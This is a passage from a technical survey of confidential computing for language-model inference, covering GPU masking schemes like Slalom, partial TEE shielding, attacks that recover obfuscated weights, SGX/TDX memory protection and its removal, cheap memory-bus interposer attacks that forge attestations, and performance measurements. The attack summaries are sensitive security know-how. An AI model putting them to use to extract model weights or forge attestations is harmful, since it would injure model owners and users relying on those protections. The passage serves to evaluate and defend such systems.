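1. Before the input arrives, the enclave picks a random mask *r*, as long as *x*, and computes *u* = *rW*.
2. When *x* is ready, the enclave sends *x* + *r* to the GPU.
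3. The GPU returns (*x* + *r*)*W*, which equals *xW* + *rW*.
4. The enclave subtracts *u*, which leaves *xW*.

All the numbers are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*, so only the remainder after division by *p* counts. Slalom rounds weights and inputs to fit this scheme, which lowered the accuracy of the tested image classifiers by less than 0.5%.

Suppose *p* = 101, *x* = (4, 7), and *W* has the rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). The correct answer is (4×2 + 7×3, 4×5 + 7×1) = (29, 27). The enclave has picked *r* = (60, 95), so *u* is (405, 395), or (1, 92) modulo 101. The enclave sends the GPU *x* + *r*, which is (64, 1) modulo 101, and the GPU returns (131, 321), or (30, 18). Subtracting *u* gives (29, −74). Modulo 101, −74 is the same as 27, so the enclave gets the correct answer, (29, 27).

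The host sees only (64, 1). The input (50, 50) with the mask (14, 52) would have produced the same pair, and for every other input there is exactly one mask that would too. All masks are equally likely, so the host learns nothing about *x*. But the GPU multiplies by the real entries of *W*, and the host can read them there. Slalom therefore suits a public model or one that belongs to the machine's operator.

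The enclave can use each mask only once. If it used *r* for two inputs, the host could subtract one masked vector from the other and learn the difference between the inputs.

Slalom checks the GPU's answer with Freivalds' algorithm. The enclave keeps a secret random vector *s* and computes *Ws* in advance. It compares *y*·*s* with *x*·(*Ws*), where *x* is the input and *y* is the claimed result. Suppose *x* = (4, 7), *s* = (3, 5) and *Ws* = (31, 14). The correct answer, *y* = (29, 27), passes because 29×3 + 27×5 and 4×31 + 7×14 both equal 222. If the GPU's result had led to 30 instead of 29, the first sum would be 225 and the check would fail. A wrong answer can pass by chance, but with Tramèr and Boneh's settings the probability was below 1 in 22 billion for a 50-layer network.

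Storing these vectors instead of the weights cut the enclave's memory use for VGG-16 from 550 MB to 36 MB. Tramèr and Boneh used the same processor model as Hanzlik and colleagues did for MLCapsule, along with an Nvidia Titan XP GPU. They raised VGG-16's throughput to 10.7 times that of running everything in the enclave. Part of this gain came from avoiding swapping, because VGG-16 was much larger than the enclave's memory. The figure excludes the time to prepare the masks.

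### Masks and traffic in a 7-billion-parameter model

Slalom's tests covered only image classifiers, but the amount of data it would move for Llama 2 7B can be calculated from the model's dimensions. Each layer has seven weight matrices, but some share an input, so the enclave and GPU exchange data four times per layer.

| Matrices | Numbers sent to the GPU per token | Numbers returned |
|---|---|---|
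| Queries, keys and values | 4,096 | 12,288 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| First two feed-forward matrices | 4,096 | 22,016 |
| Last feed-forward matrix | 11,008 | 4,096 |
| Total for one layer | 23,296 | 42,496 |

At four bytes per number, 257 KiB crosses the enclave boundary per layer, or about 8 MiB for all 32 layers. This is about 1/1,600 of the 13.5 GB of weights that the enclave would otherwise have to read for each token.

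The stored data is a bigger burden. The enclave can regenerate each mask *r* from a short seed, but it has to store *u*, which has one entry for every number the GPU returns. For each token, *u* takes 166 KiB per layer, or 5.2 MiB for the whole model. A conversation of 4,096 tokens would use up 21 GiB of these values, which is more than the size of the weights. Slalom stores them encrypted outside the enclave, so they need little protected memory, but the enclave has to load and decrypt them as it needs them.

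Preparing *u* also requires the same multiplication that the enclave is meant to avoid. At the 35 billion multiplications per second estimated earlier for the MLCapsule computer, this would take 0.19 seconds per token, or nearly 13 minutes for 4,096 tokens. Tramèr and Boneh consider such preparation viable when requests arrive at irregular intervals and leave the enclave idle between them, but a busy server would have no such idle time.

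This method does not work for attention, because the enclave needs the matrix in advance to compute *u*, and the keys depend on the user's text. An enclave that hides the prompt this way must therefore compute attention itself. Llama 2 7B's full KV cache takes 2 GiB, so an enclave with a few hundred megabytes of protected memory would have to load it piece by piece.

### Choosing what stays inside

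The simplest way to protect the owner's weights is to leave only public weights outside the enclave. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) starts from a public image or text classifier, keeps its early layers fixed, and retrains only the last layers for the new task. The retrained layers, which are private, run in an SGX enclave on the user's computer, and the public ones run on any hardware. In one of the paper's examples, a company installs face recognition on its employees' laptops. A thief who steals a laptop can't read the layers that contain information about the employees' faces.

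eNNclave had about 120 MB of protected memory to work with. Like MLCapsule, it loads one layer at a time, so it needs room for the largest private layer's weights and twice the largest intermediate result. Schlögl and Böhme deliberately left out page swapping because of its slowness and the risk of side channels.

Language models are harder to divide this way. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) argues that sensitive information is spread across all of a language model's layers. An owner who retrained only the last layers would probably give up some quality, and even one layer of Llama 2 7B takes 405 MB.

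TEESlice instead inserts small private slices between the layers of a public model and trains them, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection*. They also mention later work that combines such slices with small adapters, like the 17 MB one calculated earlier for Llama 2 7B.

The enclave still has to hide what the private parts compute. Suppose the host knows the public matrix *W* and sees both the input *x* and the adapted output *xW* + *xAB*, where *AB* is the private adapter. The host can subtract *xW* and, after 4,096 linearly independent inputs, solve for *AB*. A single long conversation could supply that many inputs. The enclave therefore has to mask the data it exchanges with the GPU, which again requires the stored masks and frequent exchanges used in Slalom.

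SecureInfer assigns parts of the model to the enclave or the GPU according to their sensitivity. The enclave gets the query, key and value matrices, the attention computation, the feed-forward matrices and any adapters, while the GPU gets mainly embeddings and simple operations. In Llama 2 7B, this would put 92% of each layer's weights in the enclave, or about 12 GB in total, so it would hardly reduce the need for protected memory. However, the paper is inconsistent about this division, because it also says that the GPU performs the compute-heavy matrix multiplications on encrypted data.

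Nayan and colleagues measured 8.44 tokens per second with part of the model in the TEE, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 entirely in the TEE. But their model was a customised Llama 2 with only four layers. They also list a Core i9-14900KF, a desktop processor released after Intel had dropped SGX from its desktop line, so the enclave may have run in simulation. Their security test is also weak evidence, because the attacker saw only the model's outputs, which do not depend on where the computation runs. Any protection in that test must have come from the random changes they made to the outputs.

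To protect prompts, Yu and colleagues keep only the embedding table in an enclave on the user's side and send the rest of the work to a GPU server. The enclave replaces rare words with similar ones, chosen with some randomness, and does the same to each common word with a probability of 30%. This protection increased inference time by 29% for Llama 2 7B and 38% for Llama 3 8B, compared with the same division of work without it. It also reduced the accuracy of BERT, a small language model, in classifying film reviews from 90.5% to between 82.7% and 84.5%. Because the enclave replaces rare words, a user who asks about a rare disease might get an answer about a different one.

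Many recent designs send all the large matrices to the GPU in disguised form and keep the secret of the disguise in the enclave. The GPU computes with the disguised weights, and the enclave corrects the results. In *SLIM* (ICML 2026), Wang, Guan and colleagues try to reduce the number of corrections by allowing the disguised output of one layer to serve as input to the next, so data returns to the enclave less often. They report speeds up to 13.8 times those of earlier disguise schemes.

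The table compares these designs. The memory figures for Llama 2 7B are calculated from its dimensions at 16 bits.

| Design | Main parts in the TEE | Protects | Protected memory | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom | Masks, checks and non-linear steps | Input and correctness | 36 MB for VGG-16 | 10.7 times as fast as all in the enclave |
| eNNclave | Last layers | Weights of those layers | Up to about 120 MB | – |
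| TEESlice with adapters | Private additions to a public model | Weights of those additions | About 17 MB for one adapter on Llama 2 7B | – |
| SecureInfer | Attention, feed-forward matrices and adapters | Weights | About 12 GB for Llama 2 7B | 8.44 tokens/s with four layers |
| Yu and colleagues | Embedding table and word replacement | Prompts, in part | 262 MB for Llama 2 7B | 29% to 38% longer inference |
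| SLIM | Secret of the disguise | Weights | – | Up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises |

### Recovering weights from a disguise

The main objection to leaving private weights outside the enclave is that researchers have repeatedly recovered them or used them to rebuild the model. A fully random mask would hide a weight matrix as well as it hides an input, but to correct the GPU's result, the enclave would have to multiply each input by the mask, which takes as much work as multiplying by the weights.

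Designers therefore use disguises that take less computation. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that several published schemes combine the same four operations. The enclave shuffles a matrix's columns, multiplies each column by a secret number, changes a few entries, or adds the product of two thin matrices.

These disguises are especially weak when the owner has fine-tuned a public model. Suppose a column in one of the public model's weight matrices is (3, 4) and fine-tuning changes it to (3.1, 4). Multiplying it by 7 gives (21.7, 28), and shuffling moves it elsewhere in the matrix. The ratio of the two entries is still close to 3 to 4, so someone with the public model can recognize the column. Real columns have thousands of entries, which makes a false match unlikely.

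Changing the disguise regularly doesn't solve this, because it gives the host several disguised versions of the same weights to compare. Zhou and colleagues combined such versions with the public model and a small amount of data, typically less than 1% of the original training set, to build close substitutes for models protected by three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. The largest of their four test models had only 1.5 billion parameters, but the weakness comes from the structure of the disguise, not the size of the model.

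ArrowCloak was a response to an earlier attack, ArrowMatch, which compared the directions of disguised and public weight vectors. ArrowCloak added a shared secret vector to change those directions before shuffling. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reported a way to break ArrowCloak a month before Zhou and colleagues' paper.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require a public base model. It targets designs such as TransLinkGuard, which shuffles the weights and masks the inputs to one large matrix in each layer. For Llama 3 8B, this matrix takes 224 MB in the form needed for masking. To use a new mask for every input, the enclave would have to load this matrix and multiply by it each time.

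Storing ten masks per layer with their products and mixing them in random proportions for each input saves time but weakens the protection. The stored data takes 0.7 MB per layer. With a 128-token prompt, the first token took 3.61 seconds with stored masks and 187 seconds with new ones. However, all mixtures of the ten masks lie in the same ten-dimensional space, while the input has 14,336 dimensions. Once the host has seen enough masked vectors to identify that space, it can filter out the masks and work out the secret shuffling.

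In simulations of the protocol, Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets in about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion parameters. Their copy of Llama 3 8B was exactly as accurate as the original. Storing more masks only made the attack take longer.

This attack requires the host to choose the inputs it gives the enclave, so a reliable check on the GPU's results might prevent the attack. The same paper shows how to defeat the checks in two other systems, Soter and TSQP, which send the GPU test inputs made from a small stored set. Slalom's check doesn't have that flaw because its secret vector never leaves the enclave, and Slalom uses each input mask only once.

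Newer designs mix the weights more thoroughly. SLIM blends several weight vectors together before shuffling them, so a disguised vector no longer points in the direction of a single original. Zhou and colleagues propose operations that mix both rows and columns. Against these, their own attack did no better on average than one that used only the model's answers. However, they did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

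Slalom has a proof that it protects inputs, assuming the enclave and a standard random number generator are secure. The usual evidence that disguised weights are safe is that known attacks fail, but attacks have succeeded against several of these schemes soon after publication.

### The cost of crossing the boundary

Even if an attacker cannot undo a disguise, the enclave and the GPU have to exchange data throughout the computation. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of this exchange in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H20 GPU. Its system, VeriAttn, protects only correctness, so the GPU can read both the weights and the prompt.

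In older designs, the GPU compares every token with every other and sends the scores to the TEE, which turns them into proportions (softmax) and sends these back. For a 6,000-token prompt, Llama 3 8B's 32 attention heads produce 1.15 billion scores per layer, or 2.3 GB at 16 bits, so the round trip moves 4.6 GB per layer. This would take about 0.3 seconds per layer and 10 seconds for the model at the roughly 15 GB per second that Chen and colleagues measured for transfers to the GPU. The model doesn't use the scores between a token and later ones, so skipping them could halve the transfer time.

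VeriAttn leaves softmax on the GPU as well, so the large tables cross the boundary in only one direction. The TEE checks the matrix products with a version of Freivalds' algorithm for ordinary decimal numbers. It checks the exponentials in softmax using the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. The GPU can compute the next part while the TEE checks the previous one.

The researchers ran 1,000 trials of each check, changing individual entries by at least 0.01, and the checks caught every error. The system has to tolerate small rounding differences, so a malicious host could still make changes below that tolerance.

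Chen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The ranges cover all four.

| VeriAttn compared with | First token, 6,000-token prompt | Average output token, 10,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Older division between TEE and GPU | 2.60 to 3.38 times as fast | 3.86 to 5.42 times as fast |
| Whole model in the TEE | 3.14 to 5.19 times as fast | 2.21 to 3.15 times as fast |

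For long answers, the older division was slower than not using the GPU at all. In this test, the GPU could hold the KV cache for only 2,000 tokens, and the rest stayed in the TEE's memory. Llama 3 8B's cache takes 128 KiB per token, so at 10,000 tokens about 1 GB would have to move between the TEE and the GPU for each output token, which takes 70 milliseconds at 15 GB per second. The researchers chose the 2,000-token limit, and the H20's 96 GB could hold far more, so the result applies to servers whose GPU memory is already full.

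VeriAttn avoids much of this traffic by having the processor handle part of the cache in place. In a test with the whole cache in the TEE's memory, sending 40% to 60% of it to the GPU usually worked best and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending all of it.

Fewer crossings between the enclave and the GPU make it harder to keep the data secret, because the enclave can remove a mask after a single matrix product, but not after the GPU has also applied softmax or another non-linear step. Chen and colleagues leave adding secrecy to their method for future work.

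Partial shielding therefore makes most sense where protected memory is very small. On an early SGX processor, swapping would take about 33 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B, and 8 MiB of masked traffic is a small overhead by comparison. On a server that can hold the whole model in protected memory, swapping isn't a problem, so the only benefit of partial shielding is the GPU's speed. An owner who uses it there and wants to hide all the weights has to disguise those outside the enclave with a method that nobody has proved secure.

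## Running the whole model in processor-based protected memory

Current servers can protect enough memory for a whole language model, so the system doesn't have to reload the weights or keep any of them in unprotected memory. On a single Intel server processor, Llama 2 ran about 5% to 11% slower in a TEE than without one. To support such large programs, Intel dropped a safeguard that early SGX had against attackers who can physically reach the memory. Researchers have since broken SGX and TDX with cheap devices attached to a server's memory.

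### How early SGX checked its memory

Early SGX treated everything outside the processor chip as untrusted, including the memory modules. *Intel® Software Guard Extensions (Intel® SGX) Memory Encryption Engine (MEE)* (Gueron, 2016) explained how the hardware protected data in those modules. The engine handles memory in 64-byte lines. For each line, it keeps a 56-bit counter, which goes up with every write, and a 56-bit tag computed from the line's contents, its address and the counter.

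If an attacker puts back an old line with its old tag, the tag no longer matches the counter. But the counter is also in ordinary memory, so the attacker could put back the old counter too. The engine therefore protects the counters the same way. Eight counters share a line, and one counter on the next level covers that line. Each level is an eighth the size of the one below, until the last counters fit into 3 KB on the chip, where the attacker can't change them. If a check fails, the engine blocks all memory access until the machine restarts.

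The table gives Gueron's sizes for 96 MB of data. The last column applies the same design to 48 GB, which would hold Llama 2 7B at 16 bits and about 16 full-length conversations.

| Part | 96 MB of data | 48 GB of data |
|---|---|---|
| Tags for the data | 12 MB | 6 GB |
| Counters for the data | 12 MB | 6 GB |
| Higher levels in memory | 1.5 MB, 192 KB, 24 KB | 768 MB, 96 MB, 12 MB, 1.5 MB, 192 KB, 24 KB |
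| Top level on the chip | 3 KB | 3 KB |

In both cases the tags and counters take up 27% as much space as the data. With 96 MB of data the total is 122 MB, which largely explains why applications could use only about 90 MB of the 128 MB in early SGX. On a server with 512 GiB of memory, the tags and counters would take 108 GiB.

### What the tree costs in memory reads

To check one line of data from scratch, the engine has to read the line's tag, its counter and every level of counters above it. This means reading five extra lines for 96 MB of data and eight for 48 GB. A small cache for the counters usually reduces the number of reads, because the engine can stop at the first counter it already holds. Gueron measured a slowdown of about 2% to 12% for a program that plays Go.

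A language model would slow down more than that program, because it reads gigabytes of weights for every token and almost none of them are in the processor's cache. The weights are read in order, so one line of counters serves eight consecutive lines of data. But Gueron's engine doesn't cache tags, so it reads a line of tags for every line of weights. For Llama 2 7B, this raises the traffic from 13.5 GB to 29 GB per token. At 100 GB per second, a token would take 0.29 seconds instead of 0.13. An engine that read each line of tags only once would need 0.17 seconds. These figures are calculations, since nobody has built such an engine for a memory of this size.

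The tree alone would therefore not have ruled out language models, but Intel also had to consider programs that jump around in memory, which get less use out of each line of counters and have to walk up the tree more often. According to *SecScale* (2024), Intel limited desktop SGX to 128 MB or 256 MB because a deeper tree would take longer to check.

### What Intel put in its place

Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain Intel's decision in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021. Intel had expected enclaves to need little memory, but developers had begun to put whole applications into them. The engineers could have kept more counters on the chip, but protected memory grows only in proportion to the number of counters. Protecting 48 GB without extra levels would take 1.5 MB of on-chip storage instead of 3 KB. Each level added in memory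 multiplies the capacity by eight but requires more reads.

Server processors with the newer SGX no longer use an integrity tree. They still encrypt every line of memory, which slightly delays each access but requires no additional accesses. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), removing the tree raised the protected memory limit from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Removing the tree didn't give the operating system access to enclaves, because SGX blocks such access with separate checks inside the processor. But the tree had also detected aliasing, in which software gets around those checks by making a second address lead to the same piece of protected memory. To replace that protection, the processor now marks lines written by SGX, using one of the spare bits that server memory has for correcting errors. If ordinary software reads a marked line, it gets a fixed value. If an enclave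 reads a line that ordinary software has overwritten, the processor shuts SGX down. Firmware also checks at startup that no two protected addresses lead to the same place.

The newer design provides neither integrity nor freshness against an attacker with equipment on the memory bus. Johnson and colleagues state that its encryption protects confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the encrypted data once, not one who watches it change. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result, and an observer can notice when a value returns.

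### Devices on the memory bus

For several years this weakness seemed to matter little, because earlier estimates put the cost of the necessary equipment at around $170,000. In 2025 two research groups showed that the equipment can cost far less. Their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and the server.

WireTap is a passive attack. According to Intel, the researchers recorded encrypted values that have few possible contents and built a dictionary to decode them. Battering RAM actively interferes with memory, using an interposer that gave the researchers read and write access to SGX memory. The interposer creates the kind of alias that Intel's startup check is meant to detect, but the check misses it because the alias is created after startup. KU Leuven, whose researchers took part in the work, says the Battering RAM device costs less than 50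 euros.

Both attacks worked on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory (Intel, 2025). In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues from the WireTap group extended their method to the newer DDR5. They built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000 and used it against SGX, TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. On an Intel machine with all security updates, they extracted the key used to certify the machine's attestations. They could then sign attestations for programs that ran with no protection. In one demonstration, a web interface for a language model passed its attestation checks this way.

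A forged attestation is worse for a model's owner than a leak from a single server, because the owner would send the attacker the key to the whole model.

The newest attack, from September 2026, exploits the missing freshness protection. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) use an interposer that drops selected writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and treats it as new. On TDX, the researchers switched a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and forged attestation reports. The attack needs no software flaw in the virtual machine because it uses the functions with which a hypervisor moves protected pages. The interposer works at full memory speed and takes minutes to install, whereas earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and had to slow the memory down, which someone might notice. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel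 and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that the attack's effect on SEV-SNP is more limited.

A replay attack can do little with model weights, because they never change and an old copy is identical to the current one. The guest's page tables and the KV cache do change, and DDRop took control of virtual machines by interfering with page tables.

Intel and AMD consider all of these attacks out of scope. Intel refers to the limits it published in 2021 and didn't register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about aliasing.

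Intel recommends an integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, as additional protection against aliasing. But integrity tags without counters don't provide freshness, because an old line still matches its old tag. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption of existing processors through an update.

The remaining defence is to verify where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors known to be in safe places. Checking the location is reasonable for a hospital that rents from a large cloud company, where an attacker would need both control of the server's software and access to the hardware. It doesn't help when the attacker owns the machine. MLCapsule was meant for that case, but the old processors it ran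 on, which have the counter tree, have too little protected memory for a language model.

### Llama 2 on one processor

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich made the most thorough measurements of language models in SGX and TDX. They ran Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors (Emerald Rapids). One server had two 32-core processors and the other had two 60-core processors. For SGX, they set the enclave page cache to its maximum size, so these results show how fast a model runs when it fits in the cache, not how much swapping would slow it down.

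The main test used 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output, with weights at 16 or 8 bits. The researchers measured throughput with six prompts at once and four candidate answers for each, and latency (the time to the next token) with a single prompt. They compared running the model in the TEEs with running it directly on the machine and in an ordinary virtual machine.

| One processor | Overhead |
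|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, compared with no virtual machine | 1.82% to 5.38% |
| SGX with Gramine, compared with no virtual machine | 4.80% to 6.15% |
| TDX, compared with no virtual machine | 5.51% to 10.68% |
| TDX, compared with an ordinary virtual machine | 3.02% to 7.01% |

The protection itself slows the model by about the same amount in SGX and TDX. TDX is slower overall because it also needs a virtual machine, where every address is translated a second time. Customers who already rent virtual machines have that extra slowdown anyway, so the last row is the fairer comparison for them.

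Every setup stayed below 200 milliseconds per token, which Chrapek and colleagues took as human reading speed. Some tokens took much longer than the rest in SGX and TDX. The researchers treated these tokens, about 0.64% of the samples, as outliers and left them out of the plots.

Five other models of 6 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B and Falcon 7B, had overheads of 3.1% to 13.1%, so the result isn't specific to Llama 2. The study tested only dense models, not mixture-of-experts models, which read their weights in a less regular order.

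Chrapek and colleagues traced each step of Llama 2 7B in TDX to find where the time went. The model's layers took 99.9% of it. Attention and part of the feed-forward computation added the most delay. Because both move a lot of data, the researchers concluded that memory encryption is a major cause of the overhead.

### Models that need both processors

Each processor in these servers has its own memory modules and can also use the other processor's memory, but more slowly. This arrangement is called non-uniform memory access (NUMA), and software normally handles it by placing data in the memory of the processor that will use it.

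With both processors in use, the overhead of TDX rose to between 12.11% and 23.81%, and SGX became up to 230% slower. This is partly because the link between the processors encrypts all protected data that crosses it. According to Johnson and colleagues, the link also checks integrity and freshness, so data gets stronger protection there than in memory.

Chrapek and colleagues blame most of the SGX slowdown on poor placement of the data. SGX presents all protected memory to the program as a single block, so all the data may end up in the memory attached to one processor. Half of the server's memory bandwidth then goes unused, which alone would double the running time of a model limited by memory bandwidth. Traffic over the link between processors could account for much of the remaining slowdown. TDX had a milder form of the same problem because its driver did not apply the researchers' settings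 for where to put the data.

Llama 2 70B, the model that needed both processors, missed the target of 200 milliseconds. At 16 bits it would miss the target even without a TEE, because the 16 memory modules together deliver at most 614 GB per second, so reading 138 GB of weights takes at least 0.22 seconds. At 8 bits the weights take up 69 GB, which halves the reading time and should let the model fit in one processor's memory.

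A similar problem can occur within a single processor when sub-NUMA clustering is on. This setting divides the processor and its memory into several zones, which is supposed to speed up machine learning. But the TEE drivers don't support it, and turning it on raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so the researchers turned it off.

### Page size, matrix instructions and batches

Larger pages reduce the overhead of address translation because fewer translations cover the same memory. Llama 2 7B's weights fill 3.3 million pages of 4 KiB, about 6,400 pages of 2 MB or 13 pages of 1 GB. TDX used 2 MB pages even when the researchers had reserved 1 GB pages for it. In ordinary virtual machines, using 2 MB pages instead of 1 GB pages reduced performance by 3.19% to 5.20%, so page size accounts for a noticeable part of the gap between TDX and an unprotected machine.

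Recent Xeon processors also have instructions for multiplying matrices, called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX). With 16-bit weights, AMX changed performance by only 1% to 4% for small batches, but several-fold for large ones. It also lowered the overhead of TDX by up to 30% for latency and up to 2% for throughput.

The choice of software matters as much as the TEE. Intel's extension for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses AMX and was the fastest of the programs tested. The next fastest, vLLM, took 50% longer. But with AMX turned off, Intel's software had no efficient code for 8-bit weights, and latency rose by as much as 1,700%. Quantizing a model to 8 bits to save memory could therefore make it much slower on an older processor without AMX.

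Larger batches reduce the overhead because the processor uses each decrypted weight for more tokens. In batches of 64 prompts, the throughput overhead of TDX fell to 2% with 16-bit weights, and from 9–11% to 6% or less with 8-bit weights. Latency didn't improve in the same way because the researchers measured it on both processors, and larger batches send more data over the link between them.

Longer prompts helped up to 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the growing KV cache made the overhead rise again.

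The researchers also ran a system that answers questions by searching a document database, which they placed inside TDX as well. It ran 6% to 7% slower than without protection, so an operator can protect the documents along with the model with a similar slowdown.

### The comparison with an H100

Chrapek and colleagues compared these results with those from a rented Nvidia H100 NVL, a GPU that has its own TEE. Running Llama 2 7B in the GPU's confidential mode reduced throughput by 4.4% to 7.5%, close to the overhead on the processors. The GPU was much faster than the processors, so they compared the cost of producing a million tokens.

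The cost analysis used spot prices from Google's cloud for a virtual machine with 128 GB of memory and varied the number of processor cores. With few cores, renting memory made up most of the cost. Adding cores lowered the cost per token until about 32 cores, when memory became the bottleneck and additional cores sat idle.

For a single prompt at a time, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as TDX. The gap narrowed as the batch grew, and the costs were equal at 128 prompts. With longer inputs, the GPU became cheaper at smaller batch sizes. At four prompts, doubling the input length turned an 86% advantage for TDX into a 10% disadvantage.

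Spot prices change, so the exact crossover will have moved since. Intel supported the study, which is more of a concern for the comparison with Nvidia than for the overhead measurements. But the pattern makes sense, because when a GPU serves one user, most of its expensive computing power sits idle while it waits for memory.

The processors could also hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, which the GPU could not. They also encrypt their memory, which the H100 does not.

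### Smaller models in TDX

Results from a group at the University of California, Merced seem to contradict the ETH Zurich figures. *Evaluating the Performance of the DeepSeek Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (Dong and Wang, 2025) reports that a small model ran more than twice as fast in TDX as on the unprotected processor. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025) reports the same for more models. Feng and colleagues later reported nearly four times the speed for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

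The server had two Xeon Gold 6530 processors, the same type as in one of the ETH Zurich servers. The table gives the speeds in tokens per second. The last two columns are the speed multiplied by the size of the 4-bit model file, which is roughly the amount of data the processor reads for each token.

| Model | File size | TDX | Unprotected | Data read in TDX | Data read unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
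| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 1.1 GB | 25.67 | 10.25 | 28 GB/s | 11 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 4.7 GB | 6.42 | 8.53 | 30 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 GB | 3.44 | 7.13 | 31 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | – | 12.83 | 2.71 | – | – |

The TDX results are consistent with one another. The virtual machine read about 30 GB per second regardless of the model, so a model eight times as large ran at about one-eighth the speed. The unprotected results are inconsistent, because the 3-billion-parameter model ran at less than half the speed of the 14-billion-parameter one, which makes no sense if both had the same resources. A fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also generated only 1.99 tokens per second without protection, compared with 8.53 for the original.

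TDX only adds work to each memory access, so something else must have slowed the unprotected runs, probably fewer cores or poorly chosen settings. Dong and colleagues instead suggest that TDX makes better use of the processor. The papers also describe the setup inconsistently. Dong and Wang give the TDX machine 32 cores and 100 GB of memory in one place and 62 cores and 510 GB in another, with almost the same speeds. These studies therefore don't show that TDX speeds up a model, and the ETH Zurich comparison is the better guide to its overhead.

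The TDX figures are still useful for planning. The 14-billion-parameter model took 9 GB at 4 bits, 16 GB at 8 bits and 30 GB at 16 bits, so even the smaller of the two reported machines had plenty of memory. Smaller files also increased speed, as expected. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 8.89 tokens per second at 16 bits to 25.67 at 4 bits.

### Which older claims still hold

Many papers state that language models are too large for SGX. This is still true of the desktop processors and small servers that have the counter tree. They have at most 512 MB of protected memory, which a software update can't increase, and even a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B takes 3.4 GB.

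The SGX memory limit of approximately 1 GB is wrong for current Xeon servers. Dong and colleagues still give this figure, citing papers from 2022 and 2023, and present TDX as the way around it, but Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 in SGX on the same type of processor. On such a server, the size of protected memory is no longer a reason to prefer TDX to SGX.

A dense language model runs at a practical speed in either SGX or TDX if it fits in the memory attached to one processor. When a model has to spread over both processors, it is fair to call SGX impractically slow, but TDX is still usable, with an overhead of up to 24%. A mixture-of-experts model such as MiniMax-M2 needs 230 GB at 8 bits, which would nearly fill the 256 GiB attached to one processor in the ETH Zurich servers, so larger models of this kind will need both processors.

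Some older descriptions of SGX as secure against an attacker who tampers with the memory modules apply only to processors with the counter tree. On any of these servers, the host can still observe page accesses, even when the whole model fits in protected memory.

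## Confidential GPUs and the traffic between processor and GPU

A GPU with its own TEE runs a language model at nearly full speed when the weights and KV cache fit in its memory. If they don't fit, the serving software keeps some of them in the processor's memory and copies them to the GPU when needed. The system has to encrypt the data for every copy, which makes copying five to ten times slower on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs.

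### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

These GPUs only work together with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. In a company white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how the two connect:

1. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and the host assigns it to the virtual machine.
2. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a secret session key with the firmware on the GPU. They use the same kind of key exchange as an enclave and a remote user.
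3. The GPU provides a signed report on its hardware and firmware.
4. If the report passes the check, programs can start using the GPU.
5. Before the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU's state.

The key that signs the GPU's attestation report is built into the chip, and software can't read it. According to NVIDIA, its attestation service checks this report together with the processor's measurements, so the user has to trust both manufacturers.

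In confidential mode, the GPU keeps the data it is working on in a protected region of its own memory. Hardware firewalls stop the processor and other GPUs from reaching this region, according to an article in ACM Queue. The GPU can therefore compute on the data there at full speed.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory either, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The GPU fetches the encrypted data, decrypts it and stores it in the protected region. Results return the same way. The host can read the buffer, but the data in it is encrypted.

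The processor and GPU also encrypt each message using a counter that increases by one every time. Each side keeps its own count and never sends it. If the host replays an old message, the GPU tries to decrypt it with the current count and the integrity check fails. The traffic therefore has replay protection, which current servers lack for their memory.

The weights and prompts pass through the virtual machine before they reach the GPU, so the forged processor attestations described earlier put them at risk here too.

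### From the H100 to Blackwell and Vera Rubin

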